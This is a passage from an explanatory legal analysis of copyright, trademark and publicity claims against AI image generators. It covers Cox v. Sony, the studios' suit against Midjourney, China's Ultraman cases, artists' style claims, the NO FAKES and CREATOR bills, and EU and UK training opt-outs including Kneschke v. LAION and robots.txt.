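The best answer to who is liable may depend on where the protected expression came from. A provider looks most like a commissioned artist when a vague prompt produces a protected character, and most like a copy shop when the user uploads the picture that the output copies.

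### Cox v. Sony

The U.S. Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices linking subscribers' connections to illegal file sharing. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for nonpayment.

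A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion in damages against Cox. An appeals court rejected vicarious liability because Cox hadn't profited directly from the infringement, but upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving people it knew were infringing.

On 25 March 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

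- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, two companies had promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for infringing copyright.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder failed this description in 1984, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later.

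A company is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and fails to stop it. Many courts had previously held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) thinks the Supreme Court majority seems to have rejected that test.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's new rule. She thought earlier cases had left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. She wrote that the majority's approach would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off for piracy.

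The decision has already affected AI cases. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that news publishers suing OpenAI dropped their material-contribution claim, and that the judge refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories. But plaintiffs can still win early rulings if they allege specific help. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA that survived because the company had supplied scripts for fetching a disputed dataset.

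The Supreme Court didn't review vicarious liability in *Cox*, so the decision didn't change it. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms Inc. et al* (2026) explains that another judge, in a suit against Meta over music, listed contributory and vicarious infringement as the two kinds of secondary liability and treated inducement as a way to prove intent.

The justices stressed that Cox, an internet provider, couldn't directly control what its subscribers did online. Midjourney, by contrast, receives every prompt and makes every picture on computers that it runs or rents. This strengthens the argument that Midjourney controls the infringement or commits it directly, though it doesn't prove that Midjourney intends anyone to infringe.

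### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. sued the company a few months later. Law360's *Disney Enterprises Inc. et al v. Midjourney Inc* shows that the studios' suits were merged in November 2025.

In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. They set its pictures beside their own characters and give the prompt for each. The prompts "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard" produced pictures of those characters. Other examples show Darth Vader, Iron Man, Elsa, Shrek and the Minions. Because copyright can protect a character in a new scene, the studios don't need to match each picture to a frame from a film.

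Many of the prompts name a character and add words such as "movie still, screencap", so the user is practically asking for a copy. Two others are more damaging to Midjourney because they don't name the character that appeared, which makes it hard to argue that the user chose to copy it. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and the single word "Pixar" produced Sulley, the furry blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.*

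The studios claim that Midjourney infringed directly by copying their works for training and by making, displaying and distributing the pictures. They describe the service as looking up stored data about their characters, which is accurate only to the extent that the model has memorised them.

The studios also claim secondary liability, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers are the "volitional actors". To show control, they point out that the company selects its training data, can block prompts and already filters out violence and nudity. To show profit, they cite subscriptions costing $10 to $120 a month and revenue of $300 million in 2024. More expensive plans let subscribers make more pictures, and the studios say that the chance to make pictures of their characters attracts customers.

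Those facts support a stronger vicarious liability claim than the one against Cox, whose subscribers paid for internet access whether or not they pirated music. The studios would still have to show that infringement draws customers to Midjourney, because some of its revenue comes from people who make lawful pictures.

The studios want damages of up to the statutory maximum for each infringed work. They also want an order barring Midjourney from offering its image service, or the video service it was then preparing, without measures to prevent infringement. They had asked for such measures before suing, but Midjourney released a new version of its image model instead.

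Midjourney's main defence is that training on the studios' works was fair use. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports its other answers:

- Its terms tell users not to infringe anyone's rights.
- People can have lawful reasons to make pictures of popular characters, and Midjourney can't know whether a particular user is infringing.
- The studios should have sent takedown notices with the web address of each picture they objected to.

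The terms of service help to rebut a claim of inducement, and the Supreme Court mentioned similar terms in *Cox*. They help much less if Midjourney made the copies itself. The second point is stronger, because a parody of Darth Vader may be fair use, in which case the user who makes it isn't infringing. But a company that sells pictures of Vader to anyone who asks can't defend all of those sales with a fair use defense that one customer might have.

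Takedown notices would deal with only part of the problem, because the service could still make another picture of Yoda after one was removed from a web page. The notice system gives certain online services a defence, but it doesn't require copyright owners to send a notice before they sue.

### Midjourney and Stability invoke Cox

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the contributory claim on the written pleadings. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), the company argued that the studios hadn't alleged any affirmative encouragement to infringe.

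The studios replied that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of intent and that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious liability claim in its motion, as MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports. Midjourney answered that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and on other people's actions.

The studios can't win by showing that Midjourney is tailored to infringement, because people can also use it to make many pictures that don't copy anyone's work. They therefore need to show that Midjourney induced infringement. Their best evidence is probably the Explore page, where Midjourney displays pictures that subscribers have generated. The studios say that hundreds, if not thousands, of these pictures are infringing and that the company uses the page to attract customers.

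If employees chose pictures of Yoda to promote the service, that would look quite like the marketing in *Grokster* and would be stronger evidence of encouragement than if software simply displayed whatever subscribers had made.

Midjourney's refusal to block the characters doesn't prove inducement by itself, but it may matter alongside other evidence, since the companies in *Grokster* had also declined to filter. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* thought that adding filters would move Midjourney closer to the lawful video recorder. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* notes that Disney and Universal also sued Sony over that recorder, the Betamax.

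Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled on Midjourney's motion by mid-October 2026. A ruling for Midjourney would end the contributory claim but leave the direct and vicarious claims, which are probably stronger.

PayAuthors reports that in the car-photograph suit, Stability AI argues that users, not Stability, generate the pictures, and that EVOX's contributory claim fails under *Cox*. If the court accepts the first argument, Stability isn't a direct infringer. If it accepts both, Stability isn't a contributory infringer either, and EVOX could be left pursuing individual users over the output. Runway and DeviantArt add that they didn't train the model.

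*Cox* is a bigger obstacle for EVOX than for the studios. People may subscribe to Midjourney to make pictures of Spider-Man, but few who ask for a picture of a 2021 Ford Explorer have heard of EVOX or want a copy of its photograph. It's hard to see how Stability could have encouraged them to infringe. But the same fact weakens Stability's other argument. A user who types the name of a car supplies none of EVOX's camera angles, shadows or reflections, so if the output copies those choices, they must have come from the model.

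In *Andersen*, Judge Orrick let the artists' inducement claim against Stability proceed in 2024, before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*. The artists will probably need firmer evidence of intent than they did then.

### The fight over evidence

Midjourney has sought evidence of how the studios themselves use AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data but rejected broader requests as irrelevant or privileged. According to Sizov (2026), in *Midjourney*, the studios had to disclose only uses that led to pictures and videos for consumers.

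Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling on 29 June. It also wanted evidence about internal uses, such as storyboards, and about every prompt the studios had typed into Midjourney. It argued that if the studios train models on other people's works, that would be "powerful evidence" that the industry considers such training fair (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The company also accused the studios of "unclean hands", a defence against plaintiffs who have acted wrongly in the same matter. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called the requests a "fishing expedition".

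Evidence of what the studios do could help Midjourney show that a practice is common, but not necessarily that it is fair. The prompts that didn't produce infringing pictures may be more relevant. If the studios' lawyers made thousands of pictures and kept a few dozen, the court should know how often ordinary requests produced nothing infringing. That would help show how much infringement takes place, but it wouldn't excuse the pictures that did infringe.

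The studios have obtained a much larger disclosure. On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement between the two sides on Midjourney's training data, described in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with captions and other stored data, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

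The order should make the direct claim over training easier to prove. It also lets the studios' experts search a commercial model's training data for pictures that the model reproduces, which independent researchers can't do.

### The Ultraman cases in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to hold a service liable for what it should have known. In two of the leading cases, the company that holds the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued services that worked in different ways.

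The first service let paying members generate pictures with another company's model. The second let users upload pictures, train a LoRA on them and publish it for others to use. Some users had published Ultraman LoRAs.

| | Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024 | Hangzhou courts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the service did | Generated Ultraman when members asked for him | Hosted Ultraman LoRAs that users had trained, and let others generate pictures with them |
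| Who copied directly | The service | The users |
| What the service should have done or known | It should have warned users, labelled the pictures and offered a way to complain | It should have noticed a famous character in LoRAs that it displayed prominently |
| Remedy | Filter prompts so that ordinary requests don't produce Ultraman, and pay 10,000 yuan | Stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan |

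The Guangzhou court refused to order the first service to delete Ultraman from the training data, because that service hadn't trained the model. This limit is sensible, since a company that rents a model can block requests but usually can't retrain it.

The Hangzhou Internet Court held the LoRA platform liable for helping users infringe, because Ultraman was famous, the platform earned money from the service, and it could have taken reasonable steps to prevent the infringement. A LoRA trained on one character also produces that character reliably, which makes infringement easier to foresee than with a general model. The court didn't treat the platform as the direct infringer, because users had chosen and uploaded the training pictures. An appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024.

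An American court would probably reject that reasoning after *Cox*, because "should have known" falls well short of intent. A site like CivitAI hosts many lawful LoRAs, so the site as a whole isn't tailored to infringement. The plaintiff would do better to show that the site promoted its Ultraman LoRAs as a way to make unauthorised pictures. If a LoRA contains a copy of a picture, the site might also face a direct claim for distributing that copy. However, the volitional conduct rule and the takedown system could protect a host that only stores what users upload.

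Neither approach would help Petrie much if someone published a LoRA that reproduced only her style, because the Chinese cases depended on the presence of a protected character.

### When the user supplies the picture

A user who uploads Petrie's painting chooses what to copy and tells the system to copy it. The user is therefore the natural defendant for the upload, and usually for an output that keeps Petrie's composition. Under US law, it doesn't matter that the user assumed the service had cleared the rights.

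A court can award as little as $200 per work in statutory damages, below the usual minimum, if the user proves they had no reason to think the copying was infringing. That would be hard to prove for someone who took a signed painting from an artist's website.

The upload also gives the provider a better defence, because the protected expression came from the customer, as it does in a copy shop. Responsibility is divided if a user uploads a photograph of his own daughter and asks for her as a Minion. He has every right to the photograph, and the model supplies the protected character. He may still infringe by asking for the picture, but the provider can't say that it merely processed what he gave it.

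Publishing the picture creates further liability. If a freelancer generates a book cover from Petrie's lighthouse, the publisher itself infringes by printing and selling the book, even if the freelancer never mentioned the painting. Petrie would probably sue the publisher first, since it has more money and its sales are easier to count. Most private users face little practical risk, and the Supreme Court acknowledged in *Cox* that suing individuals does little to stop widespread infringement.

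People who upload a reference image can at least compare the result with it. A user who uploaded Petrie's painting and asked for a snowy tram depot can see that the result contains her staircase and hanging boat. Someone who only types "superhero fight scene" may not recognise what the model has copied.

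## Artists' names and the appearance of endorsement

A generated picture of a tram depot in Nora Petrie's style copies none of her pictures, so she has no copyright claim over it. But if someone uses her name to sell the picture or the program that made it, she may have a claim under trademark law, state laws about personal identity or, in England, the law of passing off. None of these requires her to show that anyone copied her work.

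| Claim | What the artist has to prove | What the claim protects |
|---|---|---|
| False endorsement (section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the US trademark statute) | She has a protectable interest in her name, and the defendant used it commercially in a way likely to make buyers think she made or approved the product | Buyers from confusion, and her reputation |
| Trade dress (the same section) | Her products have a distinctive look that isn't functional, and the defendant's version is likely to confuse buyers about who made or approved it | Buyers from confusion, and the goodwill attached to the look |
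| Right of publicity (state law, here California's) | The defendant used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and harmed her | Her control over the commercial use of her identity |
| Passing off (English law) | She has goodwill, the defendant misrepresented its goods as hers or as approved by her, and this caused damage | The goodwill of her business |

The right of publicity is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on misleading anyone. California also has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, against knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent.

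England has no general right of publicity, but the law of passing off covers false endorsement. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), the racing driver Eddie Irvine won against a radio station that had altered a photograph of him so that he seemed to be listening to its broadcasts.

### Midjourney's list of names

Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz initially included right of publicity claims in their lawsuit. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists two, one under California's section 3344 and one under the state's common law. Judge Orrick dismissed them in October 2023 but let the artists try again, as Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* reports. The artists hadn't alleged that any of the companies they sued had used their particular names to advertise a product.

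In their amended complaint, the artists dropped the publicity claims and accused Midjourney of false endorsement and trade dress infringement. They relied on a message that David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, had posted on Discord, the chat platform where people used the program. It linked to what he called "our style list", a spreadsheet of about 4,700 artists' names. Five of the ten artists now suing were on it: Andersen, Ortiz, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye and Greg Rutkowski. They also said that Midjourney's online showcase displayed pictures users had made using their names.

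Midjourney replied that nothing about the list was false, because the program did recognise the names. The Fashion Law's *Artists v. AI* reports the related argument that nobody had claimed the artists endorsed anything. Midjourney also pointed to another message in which Holz said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering.

In August 2024, Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let both claims proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*. He refused to consider the message about Wikipedia at that stage because the two sides disagreed about what the discussion meant. He said that even if the list wasn't enough to suggest endorsement, the artists had also alleged that their names were used in the showcase. He left the question of whether a "reasonably prudent consumer" would be misled for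 summary judgment.

The artists still have to prove that. The list looks like fairly weak evidence by itself, since few people would think that 4,700 artists all agreed to promote one program. A showcase picture with "Greg Rutkowski" beside it is better evidence, particularly if the name reads like a credit rather than part of a prompt. A survey of Midjourney's customers could help settle the point.

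Midjourney's training data probably won't help the artists prove false endorsement. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) summarises a June 2025 ruling that the data was irrelevant to that claim. For trade dress, under the ruling, the artists needed to compare their work only with the program's output.

### Three uses of one name

If a user types Petrie's name into a prompt at home, all four claims would almost certainly fail. No buyer reads the prompt, so nobody can be confused, and the user isn't using Petrie's identity to sell anything.

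The generator's operator earns subscription fees from people who type artists' names, but accepting a customer's words is hard to call an endorsement. The artists suing Midjourney don't rely on prompts alone, since they seek to represent artists who appear on the list and whose names users also typed.

Now suppose the company advertises its generator with the slogan "Paint like Nora Petrie". She would have a good right-of-publicity claim, because the company used her name to sell a product without her permission. A false endorsement claim is less certain. In *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), the Ninth Circuit allowed a perfume seller to say truthfully that its product copied Chanel No. 5, as long as buyers weren't confused about who made it. Judge Orrick left open whether Midjourney's use of the artists' names was truthful advertising of this kind. A slogan printed above Petrie's portrait and signature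 would suggest a deal with her much more strongly than a line on a help page.

Suppose someone sells a generated poster as a "Nora Petrie lighthouse print". Buyers will think Petrie made it, so this is the strongest case for false endorsement or passing off. English law gives people a separate right not to have a work falsely attributed to them.

A disclaimer may help little if the imitated person's name is prominent. In the English case *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the *Evening Standard* had published a spoof diary in the style of the politician Alan Clark, under his name and photograph. The text at the top named the real author, but the judge found that many readers would still be misled. Clark won on both passing off and false attribution. The paper could have imitated his style if it had made the authorship clear enough.

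A seller who prominently labels the poster "AI-generated in the style of Nora Petrie, who had no part in it" is therefore much safer from claims based on confusion. The publicity claim is harder to predict, because the label still uses her name to sell goods, but the seller can argue that it is a truthful description protected by free speech. If the seller leaves her name out, Petrie has to base her claims on the look of the picture.

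### The look without the name

Trade dress usually means packaging or product design, such as the shape of a bottle, but the five artists argue that their pictures have it too. Their complaint describes Rutkowski's as "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style". Kaye's consists of three-panel black-and-white comics about her own life, loosely inked with a thin pen of fixed width. Andersen's includes a recurring young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt.

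Judge Orrick accepted that some of these descriptions might be too vague or broad on their own. He let the claim continue because he considered them together with sample pictures, the use of the artists' names and an allegation about CLIP, the software that helps Midjourney to connect words with pictures. The artists call CLIP a "trade dress database". That is a loose description, since CLIP converts words and pictures into numbers and doesn't keep a file on each artist. Casper and colleagues' experiment does suggest that an artist's name can call up a recognisable look, but the artists need more than that:

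1. **Distinctiveness.** In *Wal-Mart v. Samara* (2000), a case about children's clothes, the Supreme Court held that a product's design counts as distinctive only if buyers have come to associate it with one source. A painting's look is arguably its design, so each artist would need evidence of what buyers think. A classifier's success at sorting pictures wouldn't supply it.
2. **Non-functionality.** Courts ask, among other things, whether the design has a practical advantage and whether rivals have alternatives. Midjourney says that artistic styles are functional. The judge said the test applies to the whole combination, not to each feature.
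3. **Confusion.** A subscriber who asks for a Rutkowski dragon knows that Rutkowski didn't paint it. The artists probably have to show that other people were likely to be misled when they saw the picture.
4. **Responsibility.** The claim is that Midjourney is answerable for its users' pictures, so the artists have to show that it shares control over them. The judge accepted for now that including CLIP and promoting artists' names could amount to control.

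Most earlier cases also go against the artists. The judge acknowledged Midjourney's quotation from a leading treatise, in which J. Thomas McCarthy writes that courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style. In the best-known exception, *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha* (1992), a New York federal judge temporarily stopped the sale of posters that resembled Itzchak Tarkay's pictures of women in cafés. That judge treated the look of Tarkay's pictures much like the look of a package.

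One reason for the general rule is that trademark rights can last forever, while copyright expires. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let trademark law serve as a "species of mutant copyright law". It held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, not whoever came up with the ideas or expression in them. An artist who complains only that a picture imitates her style comes close to the claim the Court rejected.

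Getty avoided this problem in its California suit against Stability AI because it complained about an actual mark. The judge refused to apply *Dastar* to Getty's claim over generated pictures with distorted Getty watermarks (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). Getty had alleged that customers would misunderstand its relationship with Stability AI.

In Getty's English case, Stability argued that its users were responsible for any watermarks in the pictures they generated. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in at least some instances, according to Sookman (2025). By the same reasoning, an illustrator would have a better claim if generated pictures legibly reproduced their signature than if they reproduced only their brushwork.

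### Preemption and free speech

Right-of-publicity claims may fail for a different reason, because Section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that concern the kinds of work copyright covers and assert rights equivalent to copyright. Judge Orrick applied this rule to the artists' unjust enrichment claims and allowed them to try again only with theories that the Act doesn't preempt.

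In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), college athletes sued a company for violating their right of publicity by selling photographs of them for personal use. The Ninth Circuit held that the Copyright Act preempted their claim, but said it would not preempt a claim over the use of a name or likeness on merchandise or in advertising. Petrie could therefore probably object under state law to the slogan "Paint like Nora Petrie", but not to the sale of unsigned pictures that resemble hers.

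The best argument against this conclusion comes from *Midler v. Ford* (1988). After the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in a car advertisement, the advertising agency hired someone to imitate her voice. The Ninth Circuit let Midler sue, comparing a voice to a face. Petrie could argue that an illustrator's manner identifies her in the same way. But the court stressed that copyright doesn't cover a voice, while it does cover the pictures in which Petrie's manner exists. Midler also sued over an advertisement, whereas Petrie would be trying to stop people from making pictures.

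Free speech also limits these claims. Under *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), an expressive work may use someone's name unless the name has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about its source or content. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* that this protection doesn't apply when a company uses someone else's trademark to brand its own products.

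Midjourney invoked *Rogers*, but Judge Orrick wasn't sure that promoting a commercial program was expressive, and he left that question to be decided on the evidence too. The defence looks stronger for a painter who calls a picture *After Rutkowski* than for a company that publishes a list of what its software can do.

### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act, one of two bills in Congress that would add federal rights, covers a person's voice and visual likeness. Members of Congress have introduced it four times in about three years, most recently in May 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature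 bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. A companion bill is before the House Judiciary Committee.

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would not cover artistic style. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. A fake photograph of Petrie at her easel would qualify, but a picture in her style would not.

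The argument for protecting faces and voices but not styles is that a face or voice belongs to one person, while many artists may share a style. The argument against it is that most people who know an illustrator's pictures have never seen her, so a law about faces protects a part of her identity that matters little to her business.

### Adobe's proposed right against imitation

Since 2023, Adobe has promoted a federal right that would cover artistic style. Rao (2023), then the company's general counsel, asked the Senate to let artists act against people who use AI to impersonate their "likeness or style". Fortune (2023) reported that Adobe wanted victims to sue the impersonator, not the maker of the tool. It also reported that Rao thought Adobe's image generator, Firefly, was less prone to such imitation than its rivals because it was trained on licensed data. The plan suits Adobe's interests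 as a seller of image generators, but that doesn't make it a bad plan.

In June 2026, three members of the House introduced the *CREATOR Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill that Adobe supports. It covers a still picture made substantially with AI if someone intended to emulate characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist. The picture must also reproduce a combination of those characteristics in a way likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer or to "affect the commercial market" for the artist's work.

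The word "or" makes the bill much broader than false endorsement. A seller who clearly labeled a poster as an AI imitation of Petrie could still be liable if the poster took sales from her. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) describes the target as someone who fakes an artist's identity for commercial gain, and promises that fan work will stay free. But the bill has no specific exception for fan work, and its definition of public distribution includes posting a picture without selling it.

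Developers would face much less liability under the bill. The provider of a general-purpose system would be liable only if it configured the system to imitate a specifically identified artist and expressly marketed that ability. Midjourney's list might satisfy the marketing requirement, but the system's ability to imitate the people on it would not satisfy the configuration requirement. Futurism therefore overstates the bill in reporting that artists could sue platforms that allow imitation. Petrie would have a much stronger case against someone who trained a LoRA on her pictures and sold it as a "Nora Petrie generator."

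Courts could award $10,000 to $150,000 per picture without proof of the artist's losses. The right would last for the artist's life and up to 50 years afterwards.

The bill's supporters include the Graphic Artists Guild and the PLUS Coalition, whose president is Jeffrey Sedlik, the photographer from the tattoo case. The Office of Rep. Beth Van Duyne quotes the illustrator Fabiola Lara, who says that AI imitation profits from an artist's vision and skill. According to Adobe, an AI company had approached Lara with generated imitations of her own work to show off its technology. Existing law offers little help in that situation because nobody had misled her customers. The bill doesn't apply to human imitators, which addresses much of the worry that a style right would stop students from learning.

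The main objection to the bill is that its boundaries are unclear, which critics also say about copyright in style. The bill excludes genres, movements and commonly used styles, but a court would have to separate these from the features that belong to one artist. My Modern Met's *This New Law Could Finally Give Artists Legal Protection Against AI Theft* reports that many artists worry that well-funded companies would exploit this difficulty.

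The bill's market-harm provision is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than its deception provision. American courts readily allow laws against misleading commerce, but a law that penalises an honestly labelled picture because it competes too well is harder to defend. The bill includes a clause against restricting protected speech, but sellers can't tell from it which pictures are safe to sell.

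Artists could also lose control of the right, because the bill lets them assign it. A publisher could refuse to hire Petrie unless she assigned it the right. She might then need the publisher's permission to use AI to make and sell pictures in her own style.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

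## How artists opt out, and what it achieves

The CREATOR Act would let Petrie sue someone who had already imitated her. By opting out of AI training, she would try to stop developers from learning from her pictures in the first place. She can do this in three ways:

1. **Reserve her rights.** In the European Union, a reservation in the right form has legal force. A company that wants to copy her pictures there for commercial training then needs her permission.
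2. **Ask developers to leave her pictures out**, through a file on her website or an entry in a registry. They may agree, but the request alone doesn't oblige them to.
3. **Alter the pictures** before she posts them, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing.

In Germany, a line on an artist's website can legally reserve her work from AI training. US copyright law has no opt-out from training, so a developer whose copying is fair use can ignore her wishes.

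### The EU exception for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing digital works automatically to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations, and institutions such as museums and libraries, copy works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone else do so for any purpose, including a commercial one, but only if:

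- the person copying has lawful access to the work;
- they keep the copies no longer than the analysis requires; and
- the rightholder has not expressly reserved this use, which for works on the open web means doing so in a machine-readable way.

Owners can opt out of Article 4 but not of Article 3.

The directive is older than today's image generators, and lawyers have argued over whether Article 4 covers training them. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, said that Article 4 usually covers the training of generative models (KIberblick, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). He was advising on a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar added that developers may not collect data from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical barriers.

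His opinion doesn't bind the court, though the judges often follow such opinions. He addressed training only for completeness, because he thought the questions about it were inadmissible. The court has not set a date for its judgment.

### Kneschke v. LAION

The main European case on opting out concerns a copy that LAION made while compiling its dataset, before anyone trained a model on it. In 2021 LAION downloaded a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check with software whether its caption fitted. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that the agency had a clause against automated downloading in its terms of service and the website's source code. The clause was in ordinary English. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*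 quotes its ban on "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

Kneschke argued that this was a valid reservation. The text of the first ruling, published by Dalloz Actualité (2024), also includes an argument from him much like market dilution. He said the exception shouldn't apply because training makes it possible to replace the people who created the works, or at least undercuts them with a free alternative.

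He lost twice, first in September 2024, when the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim because the research exception applied. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) notes that the judges still thought the clause might be machine-readable, since large language models can process ordinary text.

The appeal court disagreed about the clause but reached the same result on 10 December 2025. Its press release, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two grounds:

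1. **Article 4 covered the copy.** The agency's clause counted as Kneschke's own, because the agency sold his pictures for him, but it wasn't machine-readable.
2. **Article 3 covered it too.** Compiling the dataset was itself scientific research, even though companies could also use the result.

On the first ground, the court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation, not just read the words, and skip the work automatically. It applied that test to the technology of 2021, before language models that could interpret such terms were widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about a download made in 2025.

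The second ground is the bigger problem for artists, because under it even a valid reservation would have failed. But it doesn't protect every company that uses LAION's dataset. A commercial developer that downloads the linked pictures needs Article 4 to cover its own copies, so a reservation that is valid at the time of the download should apply to them.

Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The court is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

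Until then, views differ on what makes a reservation machine-readable:

| Court or adviser | What counts |
|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Possibly plain-language terms, since language models can process them |
| Amsterdam District Court, late 2024 | Any format, if automated systems can detect and process it in practice |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | A ban in a policy on a public web page |
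| Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | Only a reservation that software can act on, judged by the technology of the time |
| Advocate General Szpunar, November 2026 | robots.txt, and perhaps terms of use if current crawlers understand them reliably |

The Dutch and Danish cases did not involve AI training, so they are weaker guides. An artist in the EU would be safest using robots.txt, a standard file that software can act on without interpreting prose.

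An artist who opts out would still struggle to find out whether developers had respected her choice. Szpunar pointed to the summaries of training data that EU law requires from providers of large models, but a summary is unlikely to show whether a developer used a particular work.

### The British government's retreat

Britain has no equivalent of Article 4, and its data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out, which it preferred.

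More than 10,000 people responded to the UK government's consultation on a copyright exemption for AI, and 3% backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. People who answer such consultations usually have a stake in the outcome, so the figure is a better measure of how strongly creators oppose the opt-out than of public opinion.

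The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in a statement to Parliament that the government no longer had a preferred option, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the government will not change copyright law for now. According to Hogan Lovells, the government plans to work on subjects including creator control and transparency while it monitors developments in other countries.

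British artists had a particular reason to object to an opt-out, because it would have replaced a stronger right with a weaker one. In Britain, a company that copies pictures for commercial training generally needs permission already. American artists have no legal opt-out at present, so they would gain from one. The British right doesn't cover training done abroad, as Getty's difficulties in the English courts show.

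### robots.txt and the shared signal

A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated crawlers may visit. Site owners originally used it to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. To refuse AI training, an owner has normally had to name each company's crawler in the file, and each company decides whether to comply.

Many AI crawlers obey robots.txt, the file a website uses to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up their own websites and recorded what visiting crawlers did. The training-data crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed the file, as did Common Crawl's. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, was the only major training crawler that didn't. Most crawlers that fetch pages for chatbots during a conversation also ignored it.

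An American developer takes little legal risk by ignoring an opt-out file. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* describes a US ruling from December 2025 that ignoring the file is not illegal circumvention, because the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. An artist could still sue over the copying itself.

Artists may soon be able to address several companies at once. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single instruction against generative AI training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote it and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Petrie could use it to refuse training on her portfolio alone:

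```
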